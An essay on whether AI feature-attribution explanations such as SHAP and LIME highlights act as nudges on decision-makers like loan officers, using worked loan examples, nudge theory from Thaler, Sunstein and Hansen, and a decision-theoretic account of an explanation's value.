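# AI explanations as nudges: when an explanation changes a choice without improving understanding

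## What a nudge is and what a local explanation shows

A nudge is a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do without removing any options or significantly changing their financial incentives. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the word this sense in their book *Nudge* (2008), which proposed ways for governments and firms to help people save more and live more healthily. In AI research, an explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output. For example, a bank's software may recommend that a loan officer approve an application and mark the applicant's income as the main reason.

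Such a mark can change the officer's decision, sometimes because the officer learned something from it and sometimes only because it drew attention to a figure already on the screen. Whether an explanation of this kind is a nudge, and whether it improves the officer's understanding, depends on what "nudge" and "explanation" mean.

### Cafeterias, Econs and Humans

Thaler and Sunstein's recurring example is a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the dishes influences what customers take. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) gives her three strategies: pick the order she thinks best for her customers, pick one at random, or pick one meant to make them fat. She cannot avoid putting the dishes in some order. In *Nudge*, she becomes Carolyn, who runs the cafeterias of a whole city's schools and raises or lowers the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent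 by moving dishes around. Carolyn is invented, so the figure illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it. A choice architecture is the way options and facts are presented to a person who must choose, and a choice architect is whoever sets it up. A doctor who describes the available treatments to a patient is a choice architect, and so is the person who decides what a loan officer sees on the screen.

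Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge twice in *Nudge*, and Hansen (2016), in *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, cites both definitions from the 2009 edition. The definition on page 6 covers "any aspect of the choice architecture that alters people's behavior", provided that it does so predictably, forbids no option and does not significantly change anyone's economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level therefore counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not. Page 8 defines a nudge as "any factor" that has a significant effect on what Humans do but that Econs would ignore. Econs are the perfectly rational choosers of economics textbooks, and Humans are real people. Econs would buy less candy if the government taxed it, but moving the candy to the far end of a cafeteria counter would change only how much Humans buy.

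The two statements can cover different things. A leaflet with a new and relevant fact forbids nothing and changes no prices, but an Econ would read it and act on it. Scholars still disagree about whether plain information like this is a nudge.

Thaler and Sunstein use the term "libertarian paternalism" for steering people toward what is better for them while leaving them free to choose otherwise. Their best-known example is the American workplace retirement plan. When employees had to fill in a form to join, 49 percent enrolled at first, compared with 86 percent when the employer enrolled them automatically but let them opt out.

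In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted "better off" to be "measured as objectively as possible". In 2008, as Hansen points out, the standard became whether people were better off "as judged by themselves". The two standards are closer than they sound, since the 2003 article already described an inferior choice as one that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited powers of thought and no weakness of will. It also describes a study in which employees brought in their latest retirement statements and investigators showed them the likely retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, the average one among their colleagues, and the median one. Only 20 percent preferred their own to the median. People's choices can therefore differ from what they think best on inspection, and the 2008 standard refers to what they think best.

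A nudge does not have to be paternalistic by definition, although many critics object to nudges on that ground. Supermarkets arrange their shelves to sell more, as Hansen notes, and few would call their managers libertarian paternalists. The same is true of a bank that designs its software to increase the number of loans.

A boost is an intervention that builds a skill or knowledge that people keep and can use elsewhere. In *Boosting*, Herzog and Hertwig (2024) say that a boost targets competence, while a nudge targets behaviour. They also say that behaviour goes back to what it was when a nudge is removed, whereas the effect of a long-term boost should last. An example of a boost is teaching doctors to turn the percentages of a diagnostic test into counts of patients, so that they can work out for themselves what a positive result means.

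### One recommendation, explained several ways

Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application from someone who earns 80,000 dollars a year and has 25,000 dollars of debt. An AI system's recommendation, "approve", appears below these figures, and the word "income" is highlighted in yellow. The officer is free to refuse the loan and earns the same either way. The highlight shows that income counted for a lot in the system's recommendation, but it adds no fact about the applicant, whose income was already on the screen.

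To see where a highlight like this comes from, suppose the system is very simple. It starts at 40 points, adds half a point for every thousand dollars of income, subtracts one point for every thousand dollars of debt, and recommends approval for scores above 50. This applicant gets 40 + 40 − 25 = 55. The average applicant, who earns 50,000 dollars and owes 15,000, gets 50.

A global explanation describes how a model behaves across cases. For a simple model, the formula is enough, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Models with thousands of decision trees or millions of parameters have no formula that anyone could read, so researchers have mostly turned to local explanations for them, which explain the output in one particular case. The most common type is feature attribution,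 which scores each input by how much it counted toward the output. The designer can display these scores as bars, numbers or highlighting.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, produces such scores. It takes the difference between the model's output and a baseline and divides it among the inputs. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025) describes the baseline as usually the model's average prediction. If a model only adds up its weighted inputs, and those inputs vary independently, each score is the input's weight times its difference from its average, so the scores in the loan example are easy to calculate by hand.

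| | This applicant (thousand dollars) | Average applicant (thousand dollars) | Points per thousand dollars | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | | 50 |
| Income | 80 | 50 | +0.5 | +15 |
| Debt | 25 | 15 | −1 | −10 |
| Output | | | | 55 |

(The shortcut as Lundberg and Lee print it takes the formula's constant, here 40, as the baseline. The scores then add up to 45. Their general definition requires the average prediction, and with 50 the sum comes out right.)

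Income has the largest score, so the software highlights it. But a thousand dollars of debt counts for twice as much as a thousand dollars of income, which the highlight doesn't show. The scores also depend on the comparison group. If the software compared this applicant with wealthy customers who earn 90,000 dollars on average and have the same debts as the original group, the baseline would be 70 and the score for income would be −5. Income would change from a reason to approve into a reason to refuse, even though the applicant, the model and the output stayed the same. Someone has to choose the comparison group, and that person acts as a choice architect.

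When inputs interact, the contribution of each depends on the order in which they are considered. Suppose another model has an average output of 50. Knowing only the income raises the expected output to 60, knowing only the debt raises it to 55, and knowing both raises it to 80. Income then adds 10 points if it is considered first and 25 if it is considered last. SHAP averages over all possible orders, which gives 17.5 points for income and 12.5 for debt. Fifteen of these 30 points come from the interaction between the two inputs. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that a single number per input hides such interactions, and they offer a grid with a score for every pair of inputs to show them.

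Averaging produces what economists call Shapley values, a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among those who took part. The case for it is a proof by Lundberg and Lee that, among methods that give every input a score and add the scores up, only this one meets three conditions: the scores sum to the output, an absent input scores nothing, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. These conditions concern how the scores relate to the model. They don't guarantee that a reader learns anything from the scores, and the *Survey of explainable machine learning* makes this objection bluntly.

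*Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) describes a model that predicts a mortality rate of 4 and an explanation that breaks the 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2, one number for each of four named features. A user who gets only these numbers doesn't know why they should be accepted, what they mean in medicine or why adding them makes sense, and so has received a black-box explanation of a black-box prediction. This objection is weaker when the user knows the baseline and the units, as a reader of the loan table does, and stronger for a highlight, which leaves out even the numbers.

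LIME, an older method, gets its scores by experiment, without looking inside the model (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It generates many variations of the case at hand, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest variations most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They describe the model near this one case and may be badly wrong elsewhere. In the paper's medical illustration, a model predicts flu, and the explanation shows sneezing and headache as counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The designer also caps the number of features shown, because nobody can take in hundreds of weights. With a cap of one, an explanation of the loan recommendation could name income and leave out the debt, though the debt counted strongly in the opposite direction.

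Because LIME draws its variations at random, a second run can produce somewhat different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method was fairly robust to this randomness, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this randomness as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Local explanations can still teach people something about a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. The explanation of a single prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, and anyone who saw the explanation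 and knew a little about religion could tell not to trust the 94 percent figure.

### From one case to many

SHAP values are local, since each belongs to a single prediction, but many of them together give a global picture. Calculating them for every applicant produces a grid with a row for each applicant and a column for each input. The lecture slides for LMU Munich's course *Interpretable Machine Learning* average each column after dropping the minus signs, because otherwise +15 for one applicant and −15 for another would cancel out and make an important input look unimportant. If incomes at the bank are typically 10,000 dollars from the average and debts 8,000, this gives 5 points for income and 8 for debt. Debt is then the more important input overall, even though the officer looking at this particular applicant sees "income" in yellow.

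An average can also hide risk factors that are rare in the population but large for the people who have them. Lundberg and colleagues modelled the risk of death over twenty years for 14,407 people and found such factors by examining the individual scores.

Sources differ on whether SHAP is a local or a global method. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives SHAP as an example of global explanation and LIME as an example of local. But the SHAP paper defines its values for one prediction at a time, and Molnar's textbook on interpretable models, which has separate chapters for local and global methods, puts SHAP among the local ones.

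Molnar also puts counterfactual explanations there. A counterfactual explanation shows how the output would have differed if some input had been different. For the loan, one such explanation is that the recommendation would have been to refuse if the income had been 70,000 dollars. Another is that it would have been to refuse if the debt had been 30,000 dollars. Both are true because either change lowers the score to 50. An officer who sees only one will be left thinking about income or debt, depending on which explanation the designer picked.

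The last form is the written reason, a sentence such as "Approval recommended because the applicant's income is well above average." People seem to like these. Franklin reports research in which plain-English explanations that listed a model's variables were rated clearer and more trustworthy than SHAP explanations, though people with a background in AI get more out of numbers than others do. Readers who rate an explanation as clear may still have learned little from it. Unlike a SHAP score, a written reason need not be calculated from the model. A person or a language model can write one that fits the output whether or not it describes how the model produced that output.

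### A changed choice, a better choice, a better understanding

Suppose the officer is about to refuse the loan because 25,000 dollars looks like a lot of debt, but approves it after seeing the highlight. The recommendation alone might have changed the decision. To show that the highlight changed it, an experimenter would have to give similar officers the same applications and recommendations, but show the highlight to only some of them.

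Whether the choice got better is harder to establish, because that requires a standard independent of what the officer sees on the screen. For a lender, the obvious standard is repayment, compared over many loans because a sensible approval can still end in default through bad luck. Agreement with the AI system can't be the standard, since an officer who follows the system when it is wrong about an applicant has made a worse choice. The bank's profit is also not quite the same thing as better "as judged by themselves", because an officer who does not want to lend people money that will ruin them may, on reflection, regret an approval that the sales department would welcome.

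Understanding is knowledge of the task or the model that the officer can still show without the explanation. One way to test knowledge of the model is to remove the highlight and ask the officer what the system will recommend for the next applicant, who earns 60,000 dollars and owes 30,000. An officer who has concluded that income decides the recommendation will say "approve", because 60,000 is above the average, but the formula gives 40 points and the system recommends refusal. Testing knowledge of the task requires the officer to judge new applicants with the whole system switched off.

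An explanation can easily change a choice without improving understanding, or do the reverse. If the model is good, an officer who defers to the highlight will make better decisions while the software is running, but will go back to deciding as before when it breaks down. Another officer may work out from a dozen explanations how heavily debt counts in the model, and still refuse this applicant, just as they would have without the highlight.

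Franklin sketches an experiment that would distinguish performance from lasting ability. Doctors look for pneumonia in X-ray images, some without any AI, some with an AI tool, and some with the tool and either a local or a global explanation. Two weeks later, they all do the same work unaided. If their performance is unchanged, Franklin would take that as a sign that they had become more capable. But a doctor the tool never helped would also perform as before, so the doctors who used the tool need to be compared with those who had no AI.

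## Whether an explanation fits the definition of a nudge

Researchers disagree about what a nudge is, and the loan officer's yellow highlight counts as one under some definitions but not others. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), considers the word's many meanings an obstacle to any fruitful discussion of nudging. For explanations, the most important disagreement is over whether giving people useful information counts as a nudge. If it does, almost every explanation that changes a decision is a nudge. Otherwise, whether an explanation is a nudge depends on how it changed the decision.

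### Three meanings of one word

Mongin and Cozic (2018), in *Rethinking nudge*, find three ideas of a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's book: an intervention that interferes with a choice as little as possible, one that works by using people's failures of rationality, and one that reduces the harm those failures do. An example of the third is the American rule that credit card companies must list interest separately from fees.

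Thaler and Sunstein meant these three ideas as a single concept, but Mongin and Cozic show that none of them entails another. A vaccination campaign that advertises a success rate but omits the matching failure rate uses people's sensitivity to wording without correcting it. A campaign that only informs people may save them from a mistake without using any failure of reasoning. Minimal interference doesn't entail the use of irrationality either, because a tiny change can give a rational person a reason to switch. For example, someone who always takes the cheaper of two loans will change lenders over one cent. Conversely, an intervention that uses people's overconfidence may change their beliefs a great deal, which is not minimal interference.

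If an intervention changes a person's choice while leaving their options, finances, beliefs and preferences exactly as they were, something was wrong with the decision. Either the person had good reasons for the first choice and should have kept to it, or the first choice lacked good reasons to begin with. This would apply to a loan officer who had already taken in the applicant's income, learned nothing from the yellow mark and still switched from refusing to approving. Even so, the designer may not have intended to use the officer's irrationality.

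Beliefs are on that list because Mongin and Cozic interpret "economic incentives" broadly. If the phrase covered only money, an electric shock would qualify as a nudge, since it costs the victim nothing. They therefore count a change in someone's beliefs or preferences as a change in incentives too. Oddly, this means that an explanation that greatly changes what the officer believes about an applicant is no longer minimal interference, however easy it is to ignore.

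The highlight may be a nudge in one or all of these senses. It interferes very little. If the officer gives income more weight because it is yellow, the highlight uses a failure of rationality. If the officer had skipped the income line at the end of a long afternoon, the highlight relieves such a failure. Mongin and Cozic also separate relief that helps only with the current choice from relief that teaches people something they can use again. The second kind is hard to tell from a boost. For example, a customer who sees the fees set apart on a card statement may learn to look for them when taking out a mortgage.

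### Information, argument and emphasis

Hansen rebuilds the definition of a nudge on the Econ test, the idea that Econs would ignore a nudge. He defines a nudge as an attempt to influence people's judgment, choice or behaviour in a predictable way. The influence is possible because people's limited powers of thought, biases, routines and habits keep them from acting rationally in their own declared interests, and the attempt must work by making use of those limits. A nudge therefore works independently of forbidding or adding relevant options, changing incentives, and providing factual information or rational argument.

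A nudge can work "independently" of these things even when they are present. Hansen imagines someone who has 500 dollars to persuade 500 people to answer a survey. Each person can get one dollar or a ticket in a lottery for an iPad. The two offers have the same expected value, so an Econ would treat them alike, but Humans prefer the lottery. Offering the payment as a lottery is the nudge, while the payment itself is an ordinary incentive.

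He analyses a reminder of a dentist's appointment in the same way. The reminder states a fact that the patient already knew but had stopped thinking about. An Econ with a perfect memory would not need it. The reminder changes the patient's behaviour by making the appointment salient, so it is a nudge even though it looks like information. The yellow highlight is very similar, except that it depends on limited attention instead of limited memory.

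Sunstein uses the word more broadly. "Provision of information is certainly a nudge", he wrote in *Why Nudge?* (2014), a passage Hansen quotes and rejects. *The nudging effect of AIGC labeling on users' perceptions of automated news* describes a division that fits Sunstein's usage, between educative nudges, which include warnings, reminders and disclosures such as calorie and fuel economy labels, and architectural nudges, which include automatic enrolment and simplification. Hansen objects that a calorie label makes up for missing information and would influence an Econ as much as a Human. He asks what is new about nudging if such a label counts. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) also separates nudging from informing, and points out that healthy food at eye level attracts attention without telling anyone how healthy it is.

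Hansen and Sunstein could agree completely on what a calorie label does to a customer and still disagree about whether it is a nudge. Their dispute is partly about words, but the choice of definition affects what researchers have to prove. To call an explanation a nudge in Sunstein's sense, they have to show that it predictably changes decisions and leaves people free to ignore it. In Hansen's sense, they also have to show that the change did not come from the information.

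### Local explanations as disclosure

Franklin wanted to know which kinds of explanation change behaviour and which build ability. A disclosure nudge gives people a small amount of relevant information when they have to decide. Local feature attributions do much the same for someone deciding whether to trust an AI system's advice, so Franklin groups them with disclosure nudges. Franklin also includes explanations that describe an output through familiar concepts in this group. Franklin groups global and counterfactual explanations with boosts, because people may learn from a global explanation which factors matter in a field, and from a counterfactual one when the system is likely to err.

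Franklin only proposes this idea, calling the types of explanation "adjacent" to nudges and boosts, and leaves testing it to experiments like the one with the pneumonia images.

Franklin's comparison also has an internal tension. Franklin follows Sunstein in describing disclosure nudges as educative and aimed at slow, deliberate thinking, and says they are useful because they reduce uncertainty, leave out irrelevant facts, and make the relevant ones more salient. A person has to learn something to become less uncertain, but a fact can become more salient without anyone learning anything. If the officer has already read the highlighted income, the highlight may only make it more salient. The highlight would then be a nudge under Hansen's definition because it does not work by disclosure, but a nudge under Franklin's comparison because it does.

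The form of an explanation also doesn't determine what people learn from it. The explanation of the newsgroup classifier was local, but readers could apply what they learned to every later prediction. A counterfactual explanation can steer attention, as a highlight does. Franklin's sorting is a reasonable first guess about typical cases, but each explanation needs to be tested individually.

### Four explanations under three definitions

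The differences between the definitions are easier to see in particular cases. Suppose each of the following explanations predictably changes loan officers' decisions.

| Explanation | Definition on page 6 of *Nudge* | Econ test | Hansen's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reveals missed payments that the officer had no way of seeing | Nudge | Not a nudge | Not a nudge |
| It highlights an income already on the screen | Nudge | Nudge, unless the officer learns something about the system from it | Nudge, if the designer relies on the pull of the colour |
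| It is empty: "Approval recommended because the application qualifies" | Nudge | Nudge | Nudge, if someone adds it to influence the officer |
| It falsely names income as the main reason | Nudge | Not a nudge, if an Econ would believe it too | Not a nudge, if ordinary trust does the work |

All four meet the page 6 definition, since none forbids anything, costs anything or is hard to ignore. Read literally, that definition counts both a useful disclosure and a lie as nudges.

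The missed payments would influence an Econ if the officer had no other access to them, because they would be new information relevant to the loan. If they had been on page nine of a file that the officer didn't open, an Econ would already have read them, and pointing them out would be more like reminding a patient of an appointment.

The highlight can give the officer useful information about the system, even though it adds no fact about the applicant. Suppose the applicant mentioned in an interview that her job ends next month. An officer who learns that the system relied on her salary now has a good reason to discount its advice, as an Econ would. An Econ could ignore the highlight altogether only if she knew both the application and the model's formula, which together determine where it goes (in formal models, this is a theorem about redundant explanations). Most officers do not know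 the formula, so a real attribution always gives them something to learn, though they may not learn it.

The empty explanation is the clearest nudge of the four. Hansen argues that logical fallacies are nudges when people use them to persuade, since they would not convince an Econ and work only because human thinking is limited. Giving the approval as the reason for the approval is circular reasoning, a well-known logical fallacy.

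A false attribution resembles a fallacy, but it misleads through a bad premise rather than a bad inference. An Econ would spot a fallacy, but with no grounds for suspicion would accept a false statement and reason correctly from it to a wrong conclusion. Hansen doesn't discuss false statements of this kind, but his conditions imply that they are not nudges if they work through the ordinary trust people place in a plausible source. In that case, "deception" is a better word for them. If the officer believes the statement only because a computer printed it, however, a bias is involved and the false attribution is a nudge.

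### Accidents and differences between users

Whether an accidental influence can be a nudge is also disputed. For example, software may highlight the largest score only because a programmer left a default setting in place, with no thought of how many loans the bank would approve. Thaler and Sunstein's definitions cover "any aspect" of the choice architecture and "any factor", which includes accidents. Hansen requires an attempt to influence, because it makes no sense to ask whether an influence was justified if nobody exerted it. He adds that the person making the attempt does not need to have the concept of a nudge, just as people can brag without thinking of it as bragging.

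Mongin and Cozic also reserve the word "nudge" for interventions, to distinguish an influence that someone uses for a purpose from one that is simply there. Piedrahita and Vermaire (2025) disagree in *Nudging for judging that p*. They hold that people can nudge others inadvertently, just as they can inadvertently give them reasons, but they accept that ethics has a special interest in intentional nudges.

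Suppose the bank discovers after six months that officers approve more loans when income is highlighted in yellow, and keeps the colour for that reason. Under Hansen's definition, the highlight becomes a nudge when the bank makes that decision, even though the officers' screens stay the same. An experiment comparing screens with and without the highlight could not detect this change. Intention matters for deciding whom to hold responsible, but researchers can study how a highlight affects decisions without knowing why someone added it.

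It is harder to show that explanations meet the definition's requirement of a "predictable" effect. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, conclude that an intervention can be highly effective in some conditions and useless or counterproductive in others, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. *Nudgeability* (2021) cites several reviews that found fairly modest effects for all types of nudge. If "predictable" meant that experts could forecast the effect in any new setting, few of the standard examples of nudges would qualify.

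Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, defines a nudge relative to a person. A feature of a situation is a nudge for someone if it makes it possible to use a rule of thumb they are disposed to use. The person is nudged when the rule comes into play, and performs a nudged action if they then act on it. The highlight is a nudge for a new officer who tends to follow the rule "if the case is unclear, go by what stands out", but not for a veteran who always starts from the debt. Even the new officer may find a particular case clear, so that the rule never comes into play, or may be inclined to go by the yellow figure but decide against it because the applicant's employer has just closed.

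An average can hide these effects. Suppose there are 100 new officers and 100 veterans who distrust the software. The highlight leads ten new officers to approve a loan they would have refused, and ten veterans to refuse one they would have approved. The approval rate stays the same although twenty decisions have changed, and a manager who knew the staff might have predicted all twenty.

People may also take a highlight to mean something that its designer didn't intend. In *Nudges for people who think*, Szollosi, Wang‑Ly and Newell (2025) reject the common view that people think as little as possible. They argue that a nudge's effect depends on how far people and choice architects see the choice in the same way. For example, a designer might use yellow to mean "this is why", but an officer might take it to mean "check this" and call the applicant's employer. A sensible standard for "predictable"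 is therefore that someone could say in advance which way the highlight will influence a particular kind of user in a particular setting.

### Highlighting as implicit advice

Calling the highlight on the income a nudge assumes that a colour can add emphasis without adding information. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Neil Levy (2019) argues against this assumption for nudges in general. He claims that nudging is a way of giving reasons, in reply to the many critics who say that nudges bypass people's reasoning and so threaten their autonomy.

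Levy counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to respond to reasons according to their strength, which it can do quickly and unconsciously. He then argues that the standard nudges give such processes reasons, because the way someone arranges a choice shows what they recommend. Most people who set a default choose it because they think it is a good option, and others understand this. It is rational to take advice from someone who knows more, and to rely on it more heavily when one is tired or distracted, which would explain why nudges work better on people in that state.

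Researchers who study defaults have reached similar conclusions. *Nudging to donate organs* (2021) reviews the hypothesis that people see a default as an implicit recommendation from policy-makers they regard as experts. They may follow it because they have no settled preference, or because they want whatever the experts think best.

One of Levy's examples resembles the situation of someone working with an AI system. Researchers gave lung specialists a description of a patient and asked whether they would order a CT scan, and 54 percent said yes. They told other specialists that a scan had already been ordered but not yet performed, and 71 percent let it go ahead. The researchers called this a bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same in both groups. Levy answers that another doctor's order is also evidence, because it means a qualified person looked at the case and thought a scan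 was a good idea.

If a colleague points to the income figure, the officer can reasonably infer that the colleague thinks it matters. The same inference may be reasonable when a system that has processed thousands of loans highlights the figure. An Econ would then take notice of the highlight, and the second row of the table would have to read "not a nudge". The officer might even infer from the empty explanation that somebody at the bank had checked the application. Mongin and Cozic see a similar problem with framing effects, which by definition occur when people respond differently to equivalent descriptions. People in an experiment may have serious reasons to disagree that the descriptions are equivalent. Similarly, a screen with a highlight is equivalent to the same screen without it only if the highlight carries no information.

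But the comparison with defaults is limited, because a default only hints at what to choose, whereas the loan software openly recommends approval. The highlight adds at most a hint that the officer should look at income. If the highlight makes an officer approve more often, that hint must be the reason.

Grundmann (2021), in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, accepts that defaults work partly by implying advice. He cites a review of many studies in which implied advice and people's attachment to the status quo were the two most important mechanisms. To show that advice is not the full explanation, he imagines a supermarket that tells customers it stocks its shelves at random. Placing a product at eye level would then no longer imply a recommendation, but customers would surely still slightly prefer the products there.

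This is a thought experiment, and Grundmann attributes its result to products at eye level being easier to pick up. Even an Econ would prefer not to bend down. A highlight would be a cleaner test because approving a loan takes the same effort whichever figure is highlighted. The bank could truthfully tell its officers that the software now highlights a figure at random. If they still approved more loans when the income was highlighted, implied advice could not be the reason.

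Grundmann also argues from the size of the effects. A default is weak evidence, because it suggests only that someone recommends an option and presumably has grounds for doing so. Yet countries that register people as organ donors unless they opt out have much higher donor rates than countries where politicians and doctors have appealed for donors for years. If an implied recommendation achieves more than an open one, something besides the recommendation must be affecting people's choices.

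Piedrahita and Vermaire develop this into a definition for nudges that change beliefs. They agree with Levy that a nudge can give people reasons, since it is easy to find some reason for almost anything. But they count an influence as a nudge only if the strength of those reasons does not explain its effect. When a beloved actor reads the lines in a politician's advertisement, viewers get a little evidence that the lines are true, but the campaign hopes his voice and fame will persuade them far more than that evidence warrants. Showing a friend a new phone also relies on a quick, automatic process, but it is not a nudge, because the friend has every reason to believe the phone is there. So neither quick thinking nor the absence of new information shows that something is a nudge.

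The evidence on organ donation is an imperfect guide to how loan officers decide. Someone who never fills in a form becomes a donor in one country and not in another, so inaction alone could account for much of the difference between countries. A loan officer has to approve or refuse either way. A fairer comparison would show some officers the highlight and others the sentence "Income counted most in this recommendation", which gives the same information. If everyone noticed what was on their screen and the highlight still changed more decisions, the information couldn't explain the additional changes.

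Parmer has a different objection, about influences that make bad reasons salient, such as tobacco advertisements that show attractive people smoking. Levy can say that a reasoning process has gone wrong in such cases, just as he says that voters who favour the first name on the ballot are responding to a recommendation that isn't there. But unless we know what that process is and what would count as its working properly, this explains little, and Levy could describe any influence as a reason, good or bad.

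People who treat a nudge as advice should ignore it when they have reason to distrust it, but Grundmann doubts that they do. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, participants had to say which of three lines matched another after confederates of the experimenter had given an obviously wrong answer. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 37 percent of the time, although they could see the lines for themselves.

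A recent experiment points the other way. Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto (2026), in *Nudges for People Who Think*, asked people to set an imaginary thermostat, with defaults from 14 to 32 degrees Celsius. Their settings had no systematic relation to the default. Most participants thought about comfort and cost, and many were suspicious of the default. Levy would expect this of people who judge the adviser along with the advice. But participants may also have ignored the default because they already knew how warm they like their homes, and a loan officer with an equally firm view about debt might ignore a highlight for the same reason. Grundmann calls his verdict against Levy tentative and asks for more research on the mechanisms.

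Salience can also draw people's attention to a good reason without being a reason itself. In an earlier paper, *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), Levy describes "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. An officer who had overlooked the income may notice it because it is yellow, then approve the loan because 80,000 dollars is enough to repay it. Another officer may have already read the figure and give it more weight only because it is yellow. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could ask officers what the applicant earns before the highlight appears. If those who already know the answer change their decisions as often as the rest, the highlight does more than help people notice the income.

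## Formal models of information and attention

Decision theory lets us calculate whether an Econ, a perfectly rational decision-maker, would ignore a highlight. Someone who reasons perfectly, has all the facts of a case and knows what they mean would decide no better with most local explanations than without them. When an explanation improves a real person's decisions, that person must have lacked something, usually attention or knowledge. An explanation that only makes up for missing attention improves the decision without teaching the person anything.

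### Scoring a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a decision by its possible states, the available actions and a utility function that scores each combination of state and action. When a loan officer reviews an application, the state is whether the applicant will repay, which nobody knows yet, and the actions are to approve or refuse. The prior is the probability of repayment before anyone looks at the application. Anything the officer sees before deciding is a signal. The officer's screen shows three signals: the applicant's features (X), the system's prediction (Ŷ) and the explanation (Z).

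The running example is a doctor who has to decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds the disease scores 1, an unnecessary one scores 0, and not ordering one scores a fixed amount in between, say 0.5. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected score of p, so the doctor should order one when p is above 0.5. A test result that raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 gives the doctor information about the patient but has no value for this decision, because the doctor doesn't order a biopsy either way.

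The rational benchmark of a signal, R, is the average score of an ideal agent who sees the signal, works out the probability of each state from it, and takes the action with the highest expected score. Nobody who sees only that signal can do better on average. She can work out these probabilities because she knows how often each combination of signals and states occurs, for example what share of applicants with a given income and debt repay their loans. An agent who knows only the prior has to treat every applicant alike, and her average score, R(∅), is the baseline.

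These scores measure only how good the choices are, not what the officer understands.

### What an ideal agent gains from an explanation

Proposition 1 in Guo and colleagues' paper concerns explanations that software computes from the features and the prediction. For an ideal agent who already has both, the explanation adds nothing:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation adds no value for an agent who already has the features and the prediction, because it is a garbling of them. A garbling is a version of a signal that anyone could produce from the original without knowing anything more about the state. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision. Anyone with the features and the prediction could compute the explanation, so having all three can't be worth more than having those two. Anyone with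 all three could ignore the explanation, so having it can't be worth less.

In the proof, the features and the prediction completely determine the explanation. LIME's scores also depend on random draws, but the result still holds because those draws are independent of whether the applicant will repay.

Guo and colleagues add the corollary that if an ideal agent sees every feature the model uses, the prediction adds nothing either. In that case, she has no use for the explanation or the AI system.

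Proposition 1 is the Econ test stated as a theorem. An Econ who knows how income and debt relate to repayment can ignore the yellow highlight even if she doesn't know the model's formula, because learning how the model weighs the two factors could not improve her decision.

A perfectly rational person who lacked some of the relevant information would pay attention to such an explanation, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that offering one "assumes irrationality" is too strong. Their ideal agent is not only rational but also sees every feature and knows exactly how the features relate to outcomes. A real officer could reason flawlessly and still lack either kind of knowledge. If the screen doesn't show the applicant's debt, an explanation that gives debt a score of −10 reveals that the debt is above average. If the officer has just moved from another country and doesn't know how well income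 predicts repayment locally, the scores reflect patterns in the thousands of local loans the model was trained on.

The theorem therefore doesn't determine whether an explanation is a nudge. An ideal agent would also learn nothing from a statistics course, but that doesn't make the course a nudge. The Econ in Hansen's test has to be someone who reasons perfectly from what the officer could know.

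Computer scientists have a measure called usable information, which depends on what a particular reader can extract. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, illustrate it with a program that translates English into French. An encrypted English sentence contains as much information about its French translation as the original does, but the program can't use it. Decrypting the sentence adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it increases the usable information. An explanation could likewise help a person use the information in an application without adding any facts to it.

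Whether the theorem applies also depends on what is being decided. Suppose two models both recommend approving an applicant, one because of her income and the other because of a quirk in the way the bank scanned her form. The features and the recommendation are the same, and only the explanation differs. The theorem still holds for someone who wants to know whether the applicant will repay. But for someone who wants to know whether the model is sound, the explanation is new information, even to an ideal agent who sees everything else on the screen. The proof doesn't apply here because the features and the prediction do not determine the explanation. Readers of the newsgroup explanations were in this position when they noticed that the classifier relied on the word "Posting".

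Guo and colleagues also study a question of this kind, namely whether a language model's training data included toxic comments. Their explanations list the internal patterns that were most active while the model processed a text. An explanation with three patterns carried about 96 percent of the information value available for the task. But a second language model, standing in for human judges, became only 2 percentage points more accurate with three patterns and 4 points more accurate with five.

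### One useful figure

Suppose the bank's software highlights a figure on each application but shows no recommendation. Half of all applicants repay. One figure predicts repayment with 80 percent accuracy, and the others are useless. The officer knows how to read the useful figure but notices it on only half of the applications and guesses on the rest.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
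| Ideal agent who knows only the prior | 50% |
| Officer without a highlight | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% |
| Officer whose attention the highlight draws fully to the useful figure | 80% |
| Officer whose attention to the useful figure falls to a quarter because the highlight is elsewhere | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% = 57.5% |
| Ideal agent who sees the whole application | 80% |

Guo and colleagues define three values of an explanation, and the table contains everything needed to calculate them.

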